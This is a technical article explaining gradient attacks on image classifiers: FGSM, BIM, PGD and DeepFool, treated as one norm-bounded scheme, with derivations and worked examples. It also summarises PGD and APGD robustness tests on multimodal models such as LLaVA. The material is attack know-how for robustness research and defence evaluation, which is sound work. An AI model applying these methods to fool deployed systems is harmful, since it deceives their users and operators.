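# Iterative norm-bounded gradient attacks with random dithering, and FGSM, BIM and PGD as settings of one scheme

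## Adversarial examples and what a gradient attack is allowed to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained machine learning model err. The standard case is an attack on an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier's answer changes, for example from panda to gibbon. The unaltered picture is called the clean example. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) call an input adversarial if an adversary has changed it with this intent, whether or not the model errs.

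A gradient attack finds the alteration by calculus. The gradient of a model's error with respect to a picture is a list with one number per pixel, and each number is the rate at which the error grows as that pixel gets brighter. Three such attacks come up throughout the field:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and moves every pixel once, by the full permitted amount, in the direction that raises the error.
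- BIM, the basic iterative method, comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) and makes the same kind of move several times in smaller steps, with a fresh gradient each time.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and runs like BIM, but from a random point near the clean picture.

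A year later, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) described these attacks and several others as one procedure. According to the paper, FGSM, BIM and PGD differ only in whether the attacker repeats the step and whether the attacker uses random noise, which it calls dithering.

### What the attacker knows and may change

An attack is meaningful only relative to a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) includes a checklist for researchers, and one of its early items is to state a precise threat model.

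The attacks here are usually untargeted, which means they succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer. Gradient attacks are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can attack a model of their own and hope that the resulting examples also fool the unknown one. According to Kurakin and colleagues' competition report, the share of adversarial examples that transfer in this way ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

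The attacker can add a perturbation η to the clean input x, so that the model receives x + η. Ideally, the rules would forbid exactly those perturbations that a person would notice. Balda and colleagues first formulate the problem this way, using a second, "oracle" classifier to represent human perception and requiring it to give the same answer for x + η as for x. Because no one has a formula for human perception, they instead limit the size of η to a budget ε, as most of the field does.

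The size of a perturbation η is usually measured with an l_p-norm. For p = 1, 2 and so on, the l_p-norm of η is the p-th root of the sum of |η_i|^p over all pixels i. The l_infinity-norm is the limit for large p, which is the largest absolute change to any pixel. For example, in a grey picture of three pixels, with brightness measured in the levels 0 to 255 of an ordinary 8-bit image file, the perturbation (3, −4, 0) brightens the first pixel by three levels, darkens the second by four and leaves the third unchanged.

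| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (3, −4, 0) | A perturbation that uses up a budget of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l_1 | add up the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | (1, −1, 1) |
| l_2 | square root of the summed squares | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 | (2, −2, 1) |
| l_infinity | take the largest absolute change | 4 | (3, −3, 3) |

With a budget of 4, the perturbation (3, −4, 0) is allowed under the l_infinity-norm but not under the other two. The more important difference, shown in the last column, is that all pixels share one budget under the l_1-norm, whereas each pixel can change by up to the full budget under the l_infinity-norm.

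Most papers rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so an l_infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels. This budget is customary for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, 4/255 is common. None of these norms perfectly measures what people see, as Carlini and David Wagner concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They used all three distances (l_2, l_infinity and a count of changed pixels) mainly because earlier work had.

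Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why a change of a few brightness levels is enough. If there are n values, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by εmn. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the score moves by about 0.96. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the score moves by about 47, although each value still moves by only 8/255. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to appear. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit file can store.

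### The loss, its sign and its gradient

As a pixel changes, the class label stays the same and then suddenly flips, so its derivative is zero or undefined and can't guide an attack. Attackers instead compute a loss from the scores that the model uses to pick the label. Two such losses matter here.

The attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the true class. The cross-entropy is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

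The margin loss is the score of the class the model predicted for the clean input, minus the highest score of any other class. The attacker tries to lower this loss, and once it drops below zero, the model's prediction has changed.

Raising the cross-entropy is a sensible way to seek a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee one. Suppose that a model with three classes gives the true class a probability of 0.4 after an attack. If the other two classes have 0.3 each, the model is still right. If they have 0.6 and 0, it is wrong. The cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases, while the margin is 0.1 in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

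The attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy but lower the margin loss, so from here on L is the quantity that the attacker maximises, either the cross-entropy or the negative of the margin loss. Balda and colleagues minimise the margin in their main derivation and flip the sign later, so some of their formulas have a minus sign that is absent here. L(x + η) is the value of L at the perturbed input, with the label and the model's weights held fixed.

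During training, developers compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to reduce L. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇L, and adjusts the pixels to increase L. Both use backpropagation, which works backwards through the network layer by layer and gives the derivatives for all pixels in one pass. If the gradient for the three-pixel picture is (0.5, −2, 0.1), with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, darkening the second pixel by 0.01 raises L by about 0.02, and brightening the third by the same amount raises it by about 0.001. These figures are approximate because the gradient is exact only at the point where the attacker computed it. After a large enough move, it may even have the wrong sign.

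### The maximisation problem

Put together, the attacker's task is this:

maximise L(x + η) over all η with ‖η‖_p ≤ ε,

where ‖η‖_p is the l_p-norm of η. For pictures there is also the condition that x + η must still be a picture, with all its values between 0 and 1.

This is easy for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single FGSM step gives the exact answer for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. For a neural network, L is not a concave function of η and can have many separate peaks inside the budget. An attacker who climbs from one starting point reaches a nearby peak and cannot tell whether a higher one exists elsewhere.

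Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, but 300 units have up to 2^300 such patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a method for proving properties of these networks and shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case quickly. Finding the exact maximum of L is a problem of the same kind. The method did prove some robustness properties of networks with 300 ReLU units intended for use on board aircraft, but image classifiers are far larger.

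Gradient attacks therefore use an approximation. In the scheme of Balda and colleagues, the attacker replaces L with a linear function that matches it near one point, because the maximum of a linear function under a norm limit has an exact formula.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Two figures describe the outcome of an attack on a whole test set. The fooling ratio, which Balda and colleagues report, is the percentage of correctly classified pictures that the model gets wrong once the attacker has perturbed them. Robust accuracy, in the definition of *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), is the percentage of all test inputs that the model still gets right under attack. If inputs that were wrong from the start count as wrong under attack too, then

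robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − fooling ratio).

Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack with an l_infinity-budget of 8/255. Its fooling ratio is therefore about 19.6%.

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. An attack that succeeds has produced an adversarial example, but an attack that fails may have missed one that exists. Mądry and colleagues write that one "can never be certain" that an attack has found the worst case. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

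Two tests of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, show how loose the bound can be. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on the 13-billion-parameter version with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on 500 questions from the VQA v2 benchmark fell from 87.4% to 79.0%, which makes the model look fairly robust. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked the 7-billion-parameter version on the same benchmark with the same budget. A hundred steps of APGD, a variant of PGD that needs no hand-tuning, cut accuracy from 75.46% to 26.34%. A stronger sequence of APGD runs, aimed at several accepted answers instead of one, cut it to zero. The two teams used models of different sizes and scored answers differently, so their results are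 not strictly comparable. But the second team used the same model and budget for both of its attacks, so the drop from 26% to zero came from the change of attack.

Fox and colleagues' own results for a second model, Llama 3.2 Vision, suggest the same problem. Accuracy under attack was 33.0% at a budget of 8/255 and 36.2% at 16/255. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack cannot rise with the budget. The attack at 16/255 most likely missed perturbations that would have lowered accuracy further.

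Researchers who propose defences have repeatedly seen attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. One cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to the attacker although its decision boundaries have hardly moved. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack as a standard remedy and describe it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks and takes the worst result for each input. They ran it on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

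For some models, there is also a proven lower bound on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a verifier has proved that no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification, alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

### Who runs these attacks

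Much of the published work on gradient attacks comes from researchers who attack models they trained or downloaded themselves, some of them to compare designs. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) used PGD and other attacks to examine differential attention, a transformer design that subtracts one attention map from another to cancel noise. Small one-layer image classifiers that used differential attention were easier to fool than those that used ordinary attention.

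In adversarial training, the developer perturbs each training input to raise L, then adjusts the weights to lower L on the perturbed input, and repeats this throughout training. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation over the weights with the attacker's maximisation inside it. Because the attack runs at every update, developers keep it short and save attacks that need more computation for testing. For example, the four main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three steps of PGD and tested with a hundred steps and with AutoAttack.

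Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA on three-step PGD examples, with two different image encoders (the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model). With an encoder that had already gone through large-scale adversarial training, the PGD training raised average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks under their strongest attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. With LLaVA's ordinary encoder, it lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack was still zero.

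## The linearised loss and its exact solution under each norm

Close to the clean input x, a smooth loss is nearly a linear function of the perturbation η. If g is the gradient ∇L at x, then

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·g,

where η·g multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's gradient and adds up the products. The right-hand side is the linearised loss. It leaves out terms that grow with the square of the perturbation's size, so halving a small perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter. L(x) is a constant, so the attacker's problem becomes

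maximise η·g over all η with ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

Balda and colleagues call this the gradient-based norm-constrained method. The problem is convex, and they point out that an attacker can add other convex constraints and still solve it efficiently. With the norm limit alone, a formula gives the solution, so the attacker doesn't need to search for it.

### The best gain and how to reach it

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, states that

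η·g ≤ ‖η‖_p ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The l_q-norm is the dual of the l_p-norm. The dual of l_2 is l_2 itself, and l_1 and l_infinity are each other's duals. Since ‖η‖_p is at most ε, no allowed perturbation η can increase the linearised loss by more than ε‖g‖_q.

One perturbation gains exactly that much. Its i-th entry is

η_i = ε sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

Multiplying η_i by g_i gives ε|g_i|^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), and the sum over all pixels is ε‖g‖_q. Because (q − 1)p = q, the sum of |η_i|^p is ε^p, so the l_p-norm of η is exactly ε and the perturbation fits the budget.

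Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived this formula with Lagrange multipliers in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, three years before Balda and colleagues used it. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) contains a proof by Hölder's inequality that also covers the two extreme norms. For the l_infinity-norm, q is 1, so the exponent q − 1 is zero and every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. For the l_1-norm, q is infinite, and only the pixel with the largest gradient moves.

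Suppose that the gradient for a three-pixel picture is g = (3, −1, 0.5).

| Limit on η | Dual norm of g | Best perturbation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l_1 | l_infinity: 3 | ε(1, 0, 0) | 3ε |
| l_2 | l_2: √10.25 ≈ 3.20 | ε(0.94, −0.31, 0.16) | 3.20ε |
| l_4 | l_(4/3): 3.70 | ε(0.93, −0.65, 0.51) | 3.70ε |
| l_infinity | l_1: 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 | ε(1, −1, 1) | 4.5ε |

As p grows, the attacker spreads the change more evenly over the pixels. The gain also grows, but only because the same ε permits larger perturbations. The l_infinity solution ε(1, −1, 1) has an l_2-norm of 1.73ε, and a step of that length along the gradient would gain 5.55ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the l_infinity solution is about 55 times as long in the l_2-norm as the l_2 solution with the same ε.

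The two solutions can also point in very different directions. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the cosine of the angle between them as ‖g‖_1 / (√d ‖g‖_2), where d is the number of pixel values. The angle is about 36 degrees in the example. It is zero if all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, and for a CIFAR-10 image it approaches 89 degrees if one entry is much larger than all the others.

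Some details of the formula matter in practice:

- Multiplying g by a thousand leaves η unchanged. The attacker therefore spends the whole budget even where the loss is nearly flat, and Kurakin and colleagues give this as the reason why repeated sign steps make fast progress when gradients are small.
- The best perturbation isn't always unique. Under the l_1-norm, pixels that tie for the largest gradient can share the budget in any proportion. Under the l_infinity-norm, a pixel with zero gradient can move anywhere within the budget, and Lyu and colleagues leave it where it is by setting sign(0) = 0.
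- If the whole gradient is zero, the linearised loss gives no direction at all, and the attacker needs second-order terms or a different starting point.
- The formula ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Under the l_infinity-norm this is harmless: the attacker clips each value to the permitted range, and the result is still the exact solution, because the pixels don't share a budget. Under the l_1-norm it can matter a lot. With a budget of 3, the formula moves a single value by three times its entire range. Clipping that value wastes most of the budget, which the attacker should have spent on other pixels.

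### FGSM and its original results

FGSM is the l_infinity case, with the cross-entropy as L:

η = ε sign(g).

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014 as the optimal perturbation for the linearised training loss. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Two of the models were maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

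| Model and data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are large by later standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about eight times the 8/255 now customary for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. Their CIFAR-10 budget isn't comparable with 8/255 because they had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

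"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports an FGSM attack on a logistic regression model that told threes from sevens. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The model's score is linear in the input, with weight vector w, so FGSM pushes the score towards the wrong digit by exactly ε‖w‖_1.

### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of deep networks, whereas earlier researchers had suspected extreme nonlinearity. In a linear model, many tiny changes, each aligned with a weight, add up to the εmn of the previous section. They argued that developers design neural networks to behave much like linear models because that makes training easier. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and developers tune networks with sigmoid units to stay mostly in the range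 where the curve is nearly straight.

The large change in score depends on aligning the perturbation with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues note that random noise with mean zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector. If the attacker instead moves each of n values up or down by ε at random, and all weights have magnitude m, the score typically changes by only about εm√n. In the CIFAR-10 example with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that is 0.017, compared with 0.96 for the aligned perturbation.

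*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* provides evidence from a real network. As ε increased along the FGSM direction, a maxout network's class scores changed in a visibly piecewise linear way, and its wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

Later theory supports part of this account but predicts slower growth. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), the l_1-norm of the gradient, and therefore the gain of FGSM, grows as the square root of the number of inputs in many standard architectures before training. The sum εmn grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same, but developers normally give a unit smaller initial weights when it has more inputs, which reduces m. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the square-root rule implies a gain about 7 times as large.

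One gradient step is provably enough to change the predicted class in some untrained networks. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random weights and a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. They showed that a step along the gradient with an l_2-norm about 1/√d of the input's flips the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives a similar result for a broader range of activation functions. These theorems apply to random weights, so they show that a network can be vulnerable without having learned anything, but they don't establish how trained networks behave.

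The strongest evidence against the linear account comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which computes exactly where a piecewise linear network switches from one linear piece to another along a line. A clean picture and its FGSM example usually lay on different pieces, and the line in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. It does rule out exact linearity, but a function can have many pieces with nearly equal slopes and still stay close to a straight line, and FGSM only needs the predicted gain to be roughly right.

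The attack doesn't depend on whether linearity causes adversarial examples. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda et al., 2018) notes that its formulation assumes a classifier that is roughly linear around the image, which is a weaker claim than that linearity causes adversarial examples. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (Sofer, Shaked et al., 2025) still reports no clear consensus on the cause. It also found that optimisation algorithms not trained on data are vulnerable to FGSM and BIM. The attacks require only that the output is differentiable in the input and that some small change to the input has a large effect on the output.

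### When the budget is too small for the linearised classifier

To find out whether the linearised classifier errs, Balda and colleagues use the margin loss, or margin for short. Let M be its value at the clean input, and let L be the negative of the margin, so that the margin's gradient is −g. To first order, the margin after the attack is M − η·g. The best allowed perturbation reduces it by ε‖g‖_q, which gives their feasibility theorem:

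if ε‖g‖_q < M, no perturbation within the budget makes the linearised margin negative.

Suppose the margin M is 0.1 and g is again (3, −1, 0.5). With an l_infinity budget of 4/255, the margin can fall by at most 4.5 × 4/255 ≈ 0.07, so the attack fails on the linearised classifier. With a budget of 8/255, it can fall by 0.14, and the attack succeeds. The threshold budget for success is M/‖g‖_1 ≈ 0.022, which is between five and six brightness levels.

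Balda and colleagues average this threshold, M/‖g‖_q, over the test set to measure the robustness of a whole classifier. A low average means small perturbations suffice, according to the linearisation. Computing it takes one gradient per picture and doesn't require running an attack.

The gradient can grow as soon as the attacker leaves x, so the linearised estimate of the margin is not a certificate for the real network. Proving that the real margin stays positive requires a bound on the gradient's dual norm at every point within the budget. If that norm never exceeds G, the margin can fall by at most εG. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave lower bounds for individual inputs on the change needed to alter a classifier's decision.

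The linearised threshold can be badly wrong even for a simple model. Take a two-class model that computes a linear score w·x + b and converts it into probabilities with the logistic function. If the score is 8, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer has size 8/‖w‖_q. The margin between the two probabilities is 0.9993, but its gradient is only 0.00067w because the logistic curve is almost flat there. The ratio M/‖g‖_q is about 1,490/‖w‖_q, which overstates the true distance by a factor of more than 180. Using the raw scores instead of the probabilities makes the ratio exact. Balda and colleagues define their scores as representing class probabilities, so this choice affects the value of their measure.

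### The smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary

The attacker can also turn the problem around. Instead of fixing the budget and maximising the damage, they can require a mistake and minimise the size of the perturbation:

minimise ‖η‖_p over all η with M − η·g ≤ 0.

The solution points in the same direction as before and differs only in length:

η_i = M sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^q.

The solution has size M/‖g‖_q, which is the threshold in the feasibility theorem. Balda and colleagues misprint the last exponent as q − 1, which would give a step of size M under the l_infinity-norm whatever the gradient. With M = 0.1 and g = (3, −1, 0.5), the l_2 solution is about (0.029, −0.010, 0.005), with length 0.031.

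This is one step of the DeepFool attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). The l_2 version moves the picture perpendicularly onto the flat boundary of the linearised classifier. Two classes tie on that boundary, so the attack lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. The attack repeats the step until the predicted class changes.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to each wrong class and targets the nearest, which isn't always the class with the second-highest score. The distance is the score gap divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient. Suppose one wrong class trails by 0.1 with a dual norm of 2, and another trails by 0.3 with a dual norm of 10. Their distances are 0.1/2 = 0.05 and 0.3/10 = 0.03, so DeepFool targets the class that trails by 0.3, even though its score is lower.

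Balda and colleagues' margin uses only the highest-scoring rival, so their threshold in this example would be 0.05. But a perturbation slightly larger than 0.03 would fool the model, even if every class score were linear. The theorem still holds for the linearised margin. With three or more classes, though, the margin has kinks where the leading rival changes, which the linearisation at x does not capture.

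### What the solution does not guarantee

The formula gives the best perturbation for the linearised loss, but the same perturbation may raise the real loss by less than predicted, or even lower it. Suppose the loss depends on the change η in a single pixel as L(η) = η − 50η². The gradient at zero is 1, so FGSM with ε = 8/255 increases the pixel by 0.031, and the linearised loss rises by the same amount. The real loss falls by 0.018. A step of 0.01 would have raised it by 0.005, but FGSM always takes the full step and overshoots the maximum.

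Real networks show this kind of failure too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the smallest ε at which FGSM fooled a model on 90% of images. They chose 90% because FGSM never reached 100% on some datasets, even with a very large ε. Kurakin and colleagues say that FGSM takes little computation but has a low success rate, especially when the defender expects it. The high error rates reported in 2014 came from undefended models and large perturbation budgets.

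How far the attacker can trust one step depends on how quickly the gradient changes. For the l_2-norm, Mehouachi and Jabari compute

K = 2εH / ‖g‖_2,

where H measures the curvature of the loss, that is, how fast its gradient changes as the input moves. If H bounds the curvature throughout the budget and K is below 1, the quadratic term is at most a quarter of the predicted gain, so the loss must rise. In the one-pixel example, H is 100 and K is about 6.3.

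The loss can't fall if it is convex within the budget, because a convex function never lies below its tangent. Mehouachi and Jabari plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 training images and saw it become roughly convex within a few epochs of adversarial training with one-step attacks. This evidence covers only a few images and one training method, and it doesn't carry over to models trained differently.

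Even then, one step rarely finds the best perturbation. A convex loss reaches its maximum on the edge of the budget, but many perturbations lie on that edge. Mehouachi and Jabari show that the best one satisfies the same closed formula with the gradient taken at the attack's endpoint, x + η, instead of its starting point, x. FGSM meets this condition only if each entry of the gradient has the same sign at both points.

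## Repeating the linearisation in small steps

Instead of one full step, the attacker can take several shorter ones and recompute the gradient before each. Balda and colleagues turn their one-step solution into an iterative attack with T steps. Without the noise, it works like this:

1. Start with η = 0.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current point x + η.
3. Find the step s that maximises s·g subject to ‖s‖_p ≤ ε/T. The closed formula of the previous section gives the answer, with ε/T in place of ε.
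4. Add s to η and go back to point 2, until T steps are complete.

The attack costs T gradient computations instead of one. (The published listing returns the perturbation from before the last addition. This must be a slip, since the result for T = 1 would be zero.)

The one-pixel loss L(η) = η − 50η² shows the benefit of small steps. With ε = 8/255, FGSM overshot the peak at η = 0.01 and lowered the loss by 0.018. If the attacker takes ten steps of 0.0031 instead, the first three bring η to 0.0094 and the fourth to 0.0125, just past the peak. The gradient is negative there, so the fifth step returns to 0.0094. The attack then alternates between these two points and ends at 0.0125, where the loss is 0.0047 higher than at the start, out of a maximum possible gain of 0.005.

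In Balda and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, iterative attacks fooled the models more often than one-step attacks, though not always by much. The difference was larger for a network that adds colour to grey photographs. Repeated linearisation lowered the quality of its output by more than 10 decibels, so the mean squared error grew more than tenfold.

### How the error shrinks with the number of steps

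Suppose that the gradient changes at a limited rate, so that for any two points u and v within the budget,

‖∇L(u) − ∇L(v)‖_q ≤ β‖u − v‖_p.

The number β is the smoothness constant of the loss. Consider a step s from the point u, where the gradient is g. After a fraction r of the step, the gradient differs from g by at most βr‖s‖_p, so by Hölder's inequality the slope along the step differs from the predicted s·g by at most βr‖s‖_p². Integrating over r from 0 to 1 gives

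|L(u + s) − L(u) − s·g| ≤ β‖s‖_p²/2.

For one step of size ε, the error is therefore at most βε²/2. For a step of size ε/T, it is at most βε²/(2T²), and T such steps together have an error of at most βε²/(2T). Each step has a predicted gain of (ε/T)‖g_t‖_q, where g_t is the gradient at its starting point, so

L(x + η) ≥ L(x) + (ε/T)(‖g_1‖_q + … + ‖g_T‖_q) − βε²/(2T).

In the one-pixel example, β is 100 and the bound for one step is 0.049, which equals the gap between the predicted rise of 0.031 and the real fall of 0.018. For ten steps, the predicted gains add up to 0.0096 and the real gain is 0.0047, so the gap is 0.0049, a tenth as large.

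Going from one step to ten removes 90% of the original error bound, while going from ten to twenty removes only another 5% and doubles the computation. The bound only limits how far the real gain can fall short of the predicted gains. It doesn't guarantee that the attacker finds the highest loss within the budget, because small steps can still lead to a lower local maximum.

Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, study the attack as its step size goes to zero, treating it as an instance of Euler's method, which traces a curve by following its slope in short straight segments. FGSM is a single Euler step of length ε. *Adversarial Attack Based on Prediction-Correction* (2023) had made the same comparison but neglected the sign and the clipping. Weigand and colleagues keep both, and they prove that the iterates approach a curve that increases the loss as fast as possible while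 moving at a speed of at most 1 in the l_p-norm. The convergence is "up to subsequences", meaning that some sequence of ever smaller step sizes leads to such a curve, but another may lead to a different one.

Their theorem assumes that the loss is continuously differentiable, and the error bound above assumes a finite β. ReLU networks satisfy neither condition, because the gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. If the gradient jumps by J in the dual norm during a step, the jump can add an error of up to Jε/T, which is proportional to the step length instead of its square. If the path crosses only a few of these kinks, the total error still vanishes as T grows. But if the attack crosses back and forth over the same kink at every step, the total error can reach Jε however many steps it takes. This matters little for a single pixel, which stays within one step of the kink. With thousands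 of pixels, each crossing can also change the gradient signs of other pixels.

### Two ways to stay within the budget

The total perturbation from T steps of size ε/T cannot exceed the budget ε, because by the triangle inequality its norm is at most the sum of the step sizes, T · ε/T = ε.

The drawback is that the attacker uses the full budget only if all the steps agree. Under the l_infinity-norm, a pixel that moves the wrong way in k of the T steps ends at

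(T − k)ε/T − kε/T = ε(1 − 2k/T).

If two of ten steps of size ε/10 go in the wrong direction, the pixel ends only 0.6ε from its starting value. Under the l_2-norm, any turn in the path reduces the distance from the start. For example, two perpendicular steps of ε/2 end only 0.71ε away. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that the attacker also has to fix the number of steps T in advance, because the step size depends on it, and so can't simply continue a run that has not yet succeeded.

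The alternative is to take larger steps and project the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. Suppose the attacker takes ten steps of ε/4 and a pixel moves the wrong way in the first two. That puts it at −0.5ε, and six correct steps then bring it to ε, with two steps left. But larger steps don't help if the mistakes come late. If the last two steps are wrong, the pixel ends at 0.5ε, compared with 0.6ε for steps of ε/10.

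Projection replaces η with the allowed perturbation closest to it in Euclidean distance. The table shows this projection for the three-pixel perturbation (3, −4, 0) with a budget of 3.

| Norm | How to project η if it exceeds the budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l_infinity | clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε | (3, −3, 0) |
| l_2 | multiply η by ε/‖η‖_2 | (1.8, −2.4, 0) |
| l_1 | reduce all magnitudes by the same amount, but not below zero, until they sum to ε | (1, −2, 0) |

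Clipping is correct for the l_infinity-norm because this norm bounds each pixel separately. For the l_2-norm, rescaling η is correct because the triangle inequality shows that every allowed perturbation is at least ‖η‖_2 − ε away from η, and the rescaled η is exactly that far away. Most other norms have no such simple rule. Weigand and colleagues give the amount of computation projection takes as one reason why attackers rarely use these norms.

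The attacked picture must also have valid pixel values. Under the l_infinity-norm, both conditions restrict each pixel to an interval, so the attacker clips to the overlap. A pixel with brightness 250 and a budget of 8 levels can take values from 242 to 255. Under the l_2-norm, the attacker can rescale the perturbation and then clip to the valid range. Clipping only moves pixels closer to their clean values, so the perturbation stays within the budget but may not use all of it.

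The attacker has to project the total perturbation, not the individual step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* correctly describes clipping the result in its text, but its formula for iterative gradient sign clips the step instead, which has no effect if the step is smaller than ε.

### The basic iterative method

BIM uses sign steps with clipping. It starts from the clean picture, x_0 = x, and repeats

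x_(t+1) = Clip(x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t))),

where L is the cross-entropy for the true class. Clip restricts the i-th pixel value to the range from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(255, x_i + ε). Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step changes every value by one brightness level. They took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 5 steps for a budget of 4 levels, 10 for 8 and 20 for 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to let the perturbation reach the edge of the budget at a manageable cost. With a budget of 16 levels, the four extra steps allow a pixel to make two early mistakes and still reach the edge.

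Many papers call the method I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. Tao and colleagues define I-FGSM with steps of ε/T and no clipping to the budget, so readers can't reliably tell from the name BIM or I-FGSM whether an attack stays within the budget by clipping or by limiting its step size.

Kurakin and colleagues compared BIM with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They attacked Inception v3, an undefended image classifier, with budgets from 2 to 128 levels. FGSM halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32 levels and fell to almost zero at 128, where people can't recognise the pictures either. BIM was more effective below 48 levels but didn't improve beyond that.

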